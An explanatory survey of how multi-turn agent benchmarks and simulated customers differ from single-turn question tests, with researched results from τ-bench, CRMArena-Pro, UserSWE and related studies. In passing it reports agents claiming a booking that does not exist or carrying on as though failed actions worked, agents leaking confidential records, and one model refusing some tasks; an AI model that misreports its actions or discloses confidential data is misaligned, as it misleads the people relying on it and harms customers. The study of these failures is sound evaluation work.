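# Multi-turn goal-completion benchmarks for language-model agents compared with single-turn question-answering tests

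## What each kind of test measures

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever text it receives. Companies connect such models to booking systems and order databases and let them deal with customers, and two kinds of test can help them judge beforehand whether a model can do the job. In a single-turn test, the model gives one answer to one complete prompt, and the testers score that answer. In a goal-completion benchmark, the model has to complete a task over a conversation of many turns, usually with a second language model playing the customer. Both results are percentages, but it is risky to predict a goal-completion score from a single-turn score, because single-turn tests leave out much of what determines success in a goal-completion benchmark.

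### The single-turn test

An item in a single-turn test consists of a prompt, a reference answer and a rule for comparing the model's answer with the reference. For example, the prompt might be a multiple-choice chemistry question, and the rule might be that the model's letter has to match the reference letter. The score is the share of items the model gets right. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes single-turn testing as the main way of evaluating earlier language models.

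Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the *n* questions of a test are independent draws from a much larger pool that nobody has written down. The mean score *s* then estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and if every item scores 0 or 1, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A model that gets 90% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of just under one point. Independence can fail here too, since a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. When Miller corrected for this on a reading test called DROP, the standard error was three times as large. NIST, the US government's standards institute, adds in its *New Report* that testers often don't make clear whether they mean accuracy on the fixed list of questions or on all the questions like them.

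Statisticians know how to fix both problems. In any case, the items do not affect each other, so a wrong answer to question 12 does not change question 13.

Single-turn tests are inexpensive to run because each item needs only one answer. Anyone can run the same items on next month's model, and a program can do most of the marking. Since the prompt holds everything the model needs, a wrong answer means that the model either lacked a piece of knowledge or reasoned badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union pool their work on testing AI, writes in *Best Practice* (2026) that automated tests in general are scalable and consistent. It also warns that automating the marking pulls testers toward whatever a machine can score easily, so they may end up measuring a stand-in for what they cared about. In customer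 service, for example, a test might measure whether a model knows the refund rules when the airline cares about what happens to the refund.

### Agents and goal-completion benchmarks

The network defines an AI agent as a system that works autonomously toward a goal, uses tools, makes successive decisions in a loop, and decides for itself how to do the task. A tool is an external function the model can call, such as one that searches for flights or cancels a reservation. On each pass through the loop, the model writes either a message to the customer or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Engineers call that software a harness. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together.

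Business agents also work under a policy, a document of procedures and prohibitions they must follow. The policies for the five lines of business in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) range from 945 to 3,684 words. *VoiceAgentEval* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents that phone people on a company's behalf, puts the equivalent material in a brief: the agent's role, its core task, what the company already knows about the person, a standard procedure with suggested wording, answers to common questions, an opening line, and the conditions for ending the call. Xu, Li and colleagues contrast this work with single-turn question answering because the agent has to keep the procedure moving until it reaches the business goal.

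The design that many later benchmarks build on comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, which covers an online shop and an airline. A benchmark of this type has four parts:

- A task specification, which the agent never sees. It fixes who the customer is, what the customer wants and what the agent should have done by the end.
- A simulated customer, a language model that plays the person from written instructions.
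- Business records, which the agent can reach only through tools. The τ-bench airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Of the agent's 13 tools, six can change the records.
- A grader, meaning a program or another language model that decides whether the agent succeeded.

Li and colleagues write this as a tuple, *x* = (*b*₀, *g*, *T*, *U*, *C*), where *b*₀ is the initial records, *g* is the customer's goal, *T* is the set of tools, *U* is how the simulated customer behaves, and *C* is the set of hidden checks.

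An episode is one complete run of a task, from the first message to the end of the conversation. In τ-bench, the simulated customer ends the episode by sending a stop signal, and Yao and colleagues allow the agent at most 30 actions. The database must be reset before each new attempt so that changes such as cancellations don't carry over. Running episodes costs more than running a single-turn test. At 2024 prices, one attempt at a retail task cost 61 cents, with 38 cents for the agent and 23 for the simulated customer. About 96% of the agent's cost was for input text, mostly the policy and the tool descriptions.

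### One refund request, tested both ways

A hypothetical customer booked an economy ticket five days ago, bought no travel insurance and has changed her mind about the trip. Under the τ-bench airline policy, any customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers can always cancel, but economy passengers can cancel only if they bought insurance and have a reason it covers (health or weather).

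For a single-turn test, the testers put the rule and the facts into one prompt that ends with "Is this ticket refundable?" A model gets the point if it answers no, which is the reference answer.

The customer first writes that she can't make her trip next week and would like her money back. The agent has to find out who she is, get her reservation number and reason for cancelling, and check the booking for its cabin class, purchase date and insurance, which she doesn't have. It can make the inference that the single-turn test isolated only after it has these facts. It must then refuse, explain the refusal clearly, and leave the records unchanged. She may well push back and mention that she is a gold member, which makes no difference under this policy. The cancellation tool does not check the rule, so if the agent calls it, the cancellation goes through. An agent that knows the rule can therefore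 still fail by giving in on the ninth turn and issuing a refund the airline does not owe.

The episode differs from the question in four ways.

In a multi-turn test, what the agent says affects what it sees next. If it asks whether the user is cancelling for health reasons, the user may say yes, and the conversation turns toward insurance. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) is built around this dependence. Its simulated user answers whatever the agent asked, then makes two further requests based on the agent's replies. Two agents that start on the same task therefore face different conversations within a few turns, whereas in a single-turn test the next question is the same whatever the model answered.

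In multi-turn tests, the agent receives information in pieces, and often only when it asks. One ToolTurns dialogue starts with a user who has heard about "a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The user has the Los Angeles Lakers and the month of October in mind, but the agent has to find this out before it can choose sensibly among 48 available functions. Li and colleagues' simulated customer likewise discloses a set of facts only if the agent asks. Even an agent that knows the cancellation policy well can't apply it if it never asks why the customer is cancelling.

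An agent can complete a task correctly in more than one way. It may, for example, look up the booking before or after it asks for the reason. Comparing the conversation with a reference transcript would penalize such harmless differences, so Yao and colleagues did not prescribe the conversation and wrote each task so that the policy permits only one final state of the records. This method can still go wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and got the customer a better result than the task's writers had foreseen, but the benchmark counted the episode as a failure.

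An agent's actions have lasting effects. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows only one exchange per order and requires the agent to collect all the items first. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away and so could no longer exchange the other. An agent can also say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

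### From accuracy per turn to success per task

If an agent handles each turn correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task, then its chance of completing a task of *t* turns is *pᵗ*. At 98% per turn, it has about a 67% chance of completing a 20-turn task (0.98²⁰). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to give the task length at which the success rate falls to *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*.

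| Accuracy per turn | Success over 20 turns | Turns until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 98% | 67% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 138 |

Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, but single-turn tests are poor at detecting this improvement. On 1,000 questions, scores of 98% and 99% are only 1.8 standard errors apart by Miller's formula, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for calling two models different. Over 20 turns, the same two models' scores would be 15 points apart.

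Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to intuition, but their experiment shows one way it fails. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to include errors at chosen rates. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long tasks but were no less prone to copy their own mistakes.

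Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The leading models now work this way, so this mechanism is probably a smaller worry than it was. In a customer conversation, though, early errors can also spread more simply, as when an agent opens the wrong reservation and then applies otherwise correct steps to it.

The assumption that every error is fatal is also wrong, and this time correcting it raises the agent's expected success rate. An agent that mistypes a reservation number gets an error message from the tool and can ask the customer again. If an agent repaired half of its errors before they did any harm, its effective success rate per turn would rise from 98% to 99%, and its success rate over 20 turns would rise from 67% to 82%. However, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports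 that models which review their own reasoning with no outside signal do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. Episodes do provide outside signals, such as tool errors and customers' objections, but agents often fail to use them. Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts of 14 models by their most visible symptom. On average, in about 80% of a model's failures, the agent had not got past a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, and some of these agents carried on as though the action had worked. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the share was 97%. The most visible symptom may not be the cause, but the pattern suggests that most of strong agents' failures still come from not recovering from errors.

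Measured results can be above, below or close to what the formula predicts. The best agent in ToolTurns resolved 69.6% of individual requests. If its errors were independent, it would have completed at most 34% of the three-request dialogues, but it completed 39.8%. Its successes were concentrated in the same dialogues, presumably because some dialogues are easier throughout, and the formula underestimates the completion rate when that happens.

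Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, trained four small models on customer-support conversations and scored them one turn at a time, always supplying the correct history up to that point. Training raised average success per turn from 28.5% to 47.7%. When the models instead continued from their own outputs, the best one completed eight of the 77 workflows that required tools. A stricter judge, which also checked for policy violations and unmet goals, passed none.

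Compounding explains some of this. The best model got 54.6% of turns right, which compounds to a less than 3% chance of getting every turn right over six agent turns, the median length in the data. The replay also accepted only the exact tool call in the reference, so it could reject a valid alternative. But the per-turn average also obscured how much worse the models were at tool calls than at messages. After training, they wrote an acceptable message on 58.4% of the turns that called for one, but made an acceptable tool call on only 23.7% of the turns that required one. Messages outnumbered tool calls by more than two to one, so the average mostly reflected the easier kind of turn. The same thing can happen with a much more skilled agent in the refund case. If it writes ten faultless messages and then makes one wrong cancellation, its per-turn accuracy is 91%, but it has failed the task.

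## The same task given in one message and over many

A gap between scores on the refund question and the refund episode could have several causes, such as the tools, the policy or the customer who pushes back. Several groups of researchers have therefore kept the task fixed and changed only whether the model gets all the facts in one message or in pieces over many. Most models do worse when the facts come in pieces, though how much worse depends on the model, the task and which two scores the researchers compare.

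### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The best-known experiment is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split about 600 instructions from existing single-turn tests into pieces called shards. One of the instructions is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages reveal that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the last message will probably give three.

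GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation, so a model that asks a good question can get the relevant fact sooner. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The software scores each answer it attempts, and the conversation ends when one is correct or the pieces run out. The best attempt counts, which favours the multi-turn setting because the model may get five tries instead of one.

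The researchers ran 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and tool calls, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about 20 documents. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each setting. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, by 39% on average.

Rewording might explain this, since a careless cut could drop a fact. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, and the models kept 95% of their original scores. They also tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said. GPT-4o's averages on four of the tasks were:

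| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0% |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9% |
| One piece per message, then the full list at the end | 76.6% |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when it received the full list at the end of a conversation than when it received the list in a new one. The facts are the same in both cases, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts, must have caused the drop. The transcripts support this explanation, since they show models guessing at missing details, proposing complete solutions too soon, and then building on them.

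OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, lost about as much performance as the other models when the task was spread over many messages. By contrast, the reasoning models tested by Sinha and colleagues ignored errors planted in their history. Laban and colleagues suspect that the longer replies of o3 and R1 contained more assumptions, which later led to mistakes.

Splitting a task across messages does no harm if the model can handle each piece separately. GPT-4o translated German documents as well two sentences at a time as all at once. Performance drops when a new piece changes the whole answer, as when a later message in a math problem about making snowballs adds that some of them melt.

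### Several figures for one drop

The 39% loss is relative to the single-message score. For each model and task, the researchers divided the score over many messages by the single-message score, and these ratios average 61%.

The first figure in the preprint gave 35% instead, without explaining the difference. That number may come from the four tasks marked right or wrong, where the average falls from 84% to 49%, a drop of 35 percentage points. The same figure in the conference version (2026) gives 39%. The introduction to both versions describes a fall from 90% to 65% (25 points, or 28% in relative terms), which does not match the results table. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the paper, puts the drop at about 30%. It also mentions a constant degradation of about 60%, which looks like the share the models kept,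 misread as the share they lost.

### Best runs and worst runs

The ten runs per instruction let Laban and colleagues ask whether models had become worse or merely more erratic. If *S* is the set of ten scores for one instruction, then:

- aptitude is the 90th percentile of *S*, roughly the score in a good run;
- unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, roughly the gap between a good run and a bad one.

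Averaged over all instructions, going from one message to many lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. When an instruction was split across messages, good and bad runs of it were about 50 points apart. The paper concludes that models lose mostly reliability and little ability.

These findings depend heavily on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. On a right-or-wrong task, every run scores 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then solves the problem in only five of ten runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. Its success rate has halved with no measured loss of aptitude. On these tasks, intact aptitude means little more than that the model still succeeds sometimes, which shows that the task is within its reach. But a customer gets one run, not the best of ten, so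 some agent benchmarks report pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts succeed.

Reducing the randomness in the model's word choice doesn't remove the instability over many messages either. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points with one message but stayed at about 30 over many, even when the simulated user was also at its lowest setting. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

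### Misreading what the user wants

Liu and colleagues accept the drop but blame a mismatch between what users express and what models infer. They split the chance of a response *R*, given the conversation *C*, into two factors:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) · P(*I* | *C*), summed over the possible intentions *I*

The first factor is how well the model carries out a clear intention, and the second is how well it works out that intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that models fail at the second. Part of the problem is that the simulated user, unlike many real customers, never objects to a wrong assumption and moves on to the next fact. A model that has guessed wrong can easily mistake this for approval.

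One proposed remedy is a second model, the Mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The assistant sees only this request. The Mediator follows a short list of rules, such as assuming that a user who has not approved an answer is not satisfied with it. Another model derived these rules by comparing failed conversations with successful one-message prompts.

On the four right-or-wrong tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1% when the task was given in one message, 48.5% when it was spread over many, and 72.6% when it was spread over many with the Mediator. (The paper prints 92.7% for the first figure, but the four task scores average 91.1%.) The Mediator's rewriting recovered 57% of the loss, and slightly more for the two other models. A memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting is evidently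 not the main problem.

The diagnosis is plausible, but Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That argument holds on the second turn but fails by the last, because the pieces are designed to contain, together, everything in the original instruction. The Mediator recovers more than half of the loss using only the conversation and some general rules. It learned those rules from one simulated user's habits, so it is unclear how well it would work with a variety of real people.

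### Training the models to wait

Three months later, *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) showed that training can close most of the gap, at least in small models. The study used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for the missing detail while information is incomplete, and to answer only at the end. The second stage uses two copies of the model. One reads all the pieces as a list in a single message, while the other goes through the conversation turn by turn. At the final answer, training moves the second copy's probabilities for each next word toward the first copy's. Both copies have the same facts by then, so the second only has to learn how to use them when they arrive separately.

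Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 71.5% on maths problems with the list and 44.7% over many messages. The first stage of training raised the multi-turn score to 55.6%, and the second raised it to 71.7%. All five models reached 92% to 100% of their original one-message scores. The abstract gives this range without qualification, but it covers only school maths. On database queries and tool calls, the models reached at least 88% after a little extra training on each task, though some of the gain came from learning the required answer format.

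So the models could already do the task, but tended not to wait for more information before answering. The test makes waiting easy, however, because the simulated user always has another fact to offer and never loses patience. A preliminary check with a user who first stated false values and then corrected them went well, but Chen and colleagues leave uncooperative users for later work. The smallest model also lost 7.6 points with the one-message list.

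### A business benchmark with both settings

The experiments so far use puzzles and short programming jobs. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) compares the two settings on office work. Its 19 tasks in customer service, sales and price quoting include sending a support case to the right queue and spotting an invalid product combination on a quote. The agent works in a realistic copy of Salesforce's customer-management software, filled with invented records. Leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks in the single-turn setting and about 35% in the multi-turn setting.

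"Single-turn" has a looser meaning here than in an ordinary single-turn test, because the agent gets the full request in one message but can search the records repeatedly before it answers. In the multi-turn setting, the simulated user has a randomly chosen persona, such as someone who insists on high quality. This user reveals details gradually, so the agent has to ask follow-up questions as well as search.

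A fall from 58% to 35% is a relative loss of 40%, almost exactly what Laban and colleagues found. The match is weak evidence of the same effect, because Huang and colleagues changed the user's manner as well as the pace of information, and they describe no control like the bulleted list. Some of the 23-point drop may come from awkward simulated users or questions the agent never asked. The result does show that the problem extends to business tasks, where an agent can look things up but still needs facts that only the customer has.

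### Measurements on newer models

The 39% figure comes from models that are all now old. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the experiment on newer models and the loss had shrunk to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because, according to The Decoder, the team measured the new loss against the bulleted list, and the 2025 models had lost about 36% against that baseline.

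Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, used the same design in September on 750 questions that require several facts to answer. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer. When the models had no access to documents, their average score fell 17%, from 23.0 to 19.0. More than half of this loss already appeared with the bulleted list, so it came from rewording. Splitting the question over several turns lowered the score by only a further 1.5 points.

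When the models could search a collection of documents, scores were 11.7% lower in conversation than with a single message, and on average rewording accounted for the whole loss. Wording affects what a search finds, and the extra searches during a conversation made up for some of the misses. Spreading the task over several messages still mattered when the search succeeded, since the conversation scored 11.6 points lower in cases where the system found every supporting passage in both formats. Unreliability rose by 47%, far less than the 112% reported in 2025.

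Models also differ more than they did in how much they lose over several turns. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7 points in the document-search test, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests whether models can ask for the facts missing from arithmetic problems. GPT-5-mini did about as well over several turns as in one, but two of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models fell further behind as the number of missing facts grew. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in multi-turn conversations than its single-turn results would suggest.

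*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) covers the most recent models. Agents fix software bugs for a simulated developer, who often begins with a vague complaint. Tests run after each turn, and the developer uses the results to point out what is still wrong. The table gives the share of tasks that four leading agents solved and their scores on a separate set of ordinary single-turn tasks.

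| Agent's model | Separate single-turn tasks | Conversation, after 1 turn | Conversation, within 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 81.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 80.6% |

Fable's large lead after one turn disappears by the eighth. Its initial 19-point lead over Astra is too large to put down to chance, but the final ranking is unreliable because, with 72 conversation tasks, each score near 80% has a standard error of almost five points. The comparison is also not strictly like for like, since the single-turn set consists of 42 other tasks, and Wu and colleagues counted Fable's refusals of some conversation tasks as failures.

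More turns helped these agents a lot. They had extra attempts and a user who told them when they were wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the original experiment lacked such a user. So the gap persists in 2026, but it is smaller on some tasks and close to zero for some models, and the simulated user's behavior causes part of it.

### Procedure and lasting effects

A single-turn score does not predict a multi-turn score, even on the same task. Laban and colleagues' tool-call results are perhaps the clearest example. Cohere's Command A and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.5% and 97.8% when they received the instructions in one message. When the same instructions were split across several messages, Command A scored 72.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.3%.

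But these experiments score answers, and a business also cares how the agent reaches them. The policy tasks in CRMArena-Pro test whether the agent can tell if a quote or proposed solution follows company rules, not whether the agent itself follows a set procedure while dealing with the customer. Huang and colleagues separately tested one such duty, refusing requests for confidential information. The agents showed almost no awareness that they should refuse. Instructing them to be careful helped but often lowered their scores on the ordinary tasks.

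Actions also have few lasting effects in these tests. The two tools in CRMArena-Pro only search the records. In UserSWE the agent's edits carry over from turn to turn, and tests check that they haven't broken anything else, but the agent can repair a bad edit on the next turn. Laban and colleagues count only the best attempt, so earlier mistakes don't lower the score. Under that rule, an agent that cancelled the economy ticket on the third turn and correctly refused on the ninth would get full marks, although the airline would already have paid the refund.

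## The simulated customer

Most multi-turn scores so far come from conversations in which a language model played the user. If that model gives away a fact too early or accepts a bad answer, the agent's score changes even though the agent is the same. Even so, tests of older booking assistants show why benchmark designers prefer a live model to a fixed script.

### Why a script is not enough

Researchers used to test booking assistants on recorded conversations, feeding in the customer's lines one at a time regardless of what the assistant replied. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who wants Indian food. In the recording, the assistant asks about price, and the customer answers that expensive would be great. If the assistant being tested asks an equally sensible question about the part of town, it still gets the answer about price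 and has to continue from there.

When Cheng and colleagues replaced the recorded customer lines with a live simulator, one assistant's success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, and a different assistant ranked first. The simulator may have been easier to serve than the people in the recordings, so the old test may have understated the assistant's success rate by less than the full 5.6 points.

Scripts work even less well for agents that use tools, because users react to what the agent has done, and nobody can write their corrections in advance. In the sessions *PersonaForge* (2026) analyzed, users pointed out an error in 38.7% of multi-turn conversations, and 36.0% of their corrections came after the agent had used a tool.

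A model that improvises freely has the opposite weakness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TurnFlow* that such a simulator could drift away from its scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time, so they split the job into three steps. First, a language model reads the agent's message and notes what the agent did and asked. Fixed rules then determine what the customer does next, such as correcting a mistake or supplying a fact. Finally, a language model puts that action into words.

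In UserSWE, Wu and colleagues similarly fix the user's agenda but not the wording. Every agent that attempts a task meets a user with the same facts and the same sequence of moods. For instance, the user may start out vague, then blame the wrong part of the program, then become precise. The researchers drew these sequences from patterns in 20,859 real programming sessions.

### From five conversations to 150 customers

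VoiceAgentEval puts most of its effort into the written persona. Xu and colleagues built their customers in seven steps:

1. They scored real online conversations for completeness, logical consistency and informativeness, and kept the best five.
2. They wrote one structured persona by hand from each conversation.
3. A language model rewrote the five personas for other kinds of call, such as debt collection and recruitment, which brought the number to 30.
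4. They replaced names, companies and dates with standard ones to protect private information.
5. They added detail to the company's procedures and the customers' backgrounds.
6. They made the customers more human by adding memory lapses, changes of mood, biases and distractions, along with examples of how each person would and wouldn't talk.
7. They crossed the 30 personas with five personality types, which gave 150.

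OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulates five types of customer. Cooperative customers are friendly and decide quickly, while analytical customers stay calm and want information first. Hesitant customers are unsure what they need and keep asking for confirmation. Resistant customers are impatient and tend to refuse outright, and efficient customers want a quick result.

The first step probably favored orderly customers, since people who ramble or hang up halfway rarely produce a complete and consistent conversation. The sixth step added some disorder back, but the researchers and their models invented it. All 150 personas also come from the same five conversations, which limits how far the results generalize.

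A persona contains much more than a name and a goal. One example is a 21-year-old student who has browsed job websites and gets a call about work as a delivery rider. He knows roughly what riders do but not how the pay works. His persona includes:

- a question he must ask, which is how much he would earn per order;
- a stock excuse for when the agent asks for his phone number ("Hmm, maybe next month");
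- triggers for his mood, such as annoyance if the agent sounds mechanical;
- a condition for cooperating, which is that he gives his number only after the agent has answered all his main questions;
- a condition for hanging up, which is that the agent has avoided a main question twice in a row.

The last two make the conversation a real test, because even a fluent agent will not get the phone number if it recites its sales pitch and ignores the question about pay.

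### Three checks of realism

Xu and colleagues compared their simulated dialogues with human ones in three ways. On a scale of human-likeness from 0 to 9, the simulated dialogues scored 8.27 and the human ones 8.50. A judge then labeled each dialogue as human or AI-generated, and called 149 of the 150 simulated dialogues human. When real and simulated dialogues were paired, the human dialogue won 64 times and the simulated one 86 times.

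These numbers look good but are hard to interpret. The judge in the second test also called all 150 real dialogues human. A judge that answered "human" every time would have produced almost the same result, and the paper reports no trial with obviously artificial dialogues to rule this out. The paper describes both a language-model classifier and human annotators for this test without specifying whose labels the table shows.

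It isn't clear what a win means in the third test. The annotators had to say which dialogue was more likely to be AI-generated, so the 86 wins could mean that they spotted the simulated dialogues slightly more often than chance, or that they found the simulated dialogues more human than the real ones. The result is also only 1.8 standard errors from an even 75–75 split, so it may be due to chance.

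A simulated customer can also sound human but behave too agreeably. In the paper's sample call, Zhang Qiang, a bank customer, wants to know why 200 yuan left his account. He is gruff and complains that the bank broke its last promise. The agent never tells him why the money left, yet five of his last seven messages begin with "Alright", and he ends the call by agreeing to wait. The student's rule for hanging up would probably have ended this call after the agent's third message.

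None of the three checks measures whether an agent does as well with simulated customers as with people. To find that out, researchers have to give people and simulators the same tasks.

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a task's instructions, played the customer in a chat with the agent, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so any difference came from the customer.

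The simulators differed from people in style, in how they gave information, in how certain they sounded and in how they reacted when things went wrong. The table gives one or two examples of each.

| Measure | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
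| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

UserLM-8b, a small model trained specifically to imitate users, erred in the other direction by sounding too certain. It used confident phrases in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

The transcripts show how such habits help the agent. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and revealed the rest over eight turns, only when the agent asked. GPT-4o answered all three points in full sentences, including that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologized and told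 the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

The figures on reactions are the weakest of the four because Zhou and colleagues counted phrases such as "instead" across all of a customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

To compare simulators overall, they scored each behavior by 2·min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*) × 100, where *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scored 48. They then averaged the scores for the four kinds of behavior with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matched its rate with people, and how closely the simulator's survey answers matched people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, and one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better, since Claude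 Opus 4 scored 59.2 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The 77.8% is the highest of 31 simulator results, so luck may have raised it a little, but the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with the four models trained to imitate users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, and the models' low realism scores fit that explanation.

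Some of the gap of about 14 points between simulated customers and human participants may come from the participants' own mistakes. They were paid to play a role, and someone who misreads the task sheet may ask for the wrong item and cause a failure that has little to do with the agent. A real customer with a broken keyboard is less likely to make that mistake. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out careless participants, which should have reduced the problem.

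### Asking the simulator to be more difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these differences on 50 of the tasks by describing them to a GPT-5-mini simulator and asking it to behave more like a person. In the new prompt, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language roughly halved even though the prompt included instructions to show frustration. The overall realism score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged over levels of task difficulty, widened from 0.18 to 0.29.

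Testing one prompt on 50 tasks suggests that a list of human traits isn't enough, because the model also needs information about how often people show them. As the researchers say, so limited a test does not rule out prompting.

### Which model plays the customer, and for whom

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with a more varied group of people. The team first kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company comparing two agents' scores from separate reports could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the agents.

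They then gave 18 of the tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. They removed names and hints about character from the instructions so that people would talk as they normally do. The US participants were either White and spoke mostly Standard American English, or Black and spoke mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of its conversations with the Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of those with the AAVE speakers. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over it was almost 19 percentage points, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Dialect and race went together in this design, so the study can't show which features of the conversations caused the difference. The differences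 between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

Simulated customers were also a worse guide to the AAVE speakers' results. To measure this, Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and computed

*E* = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

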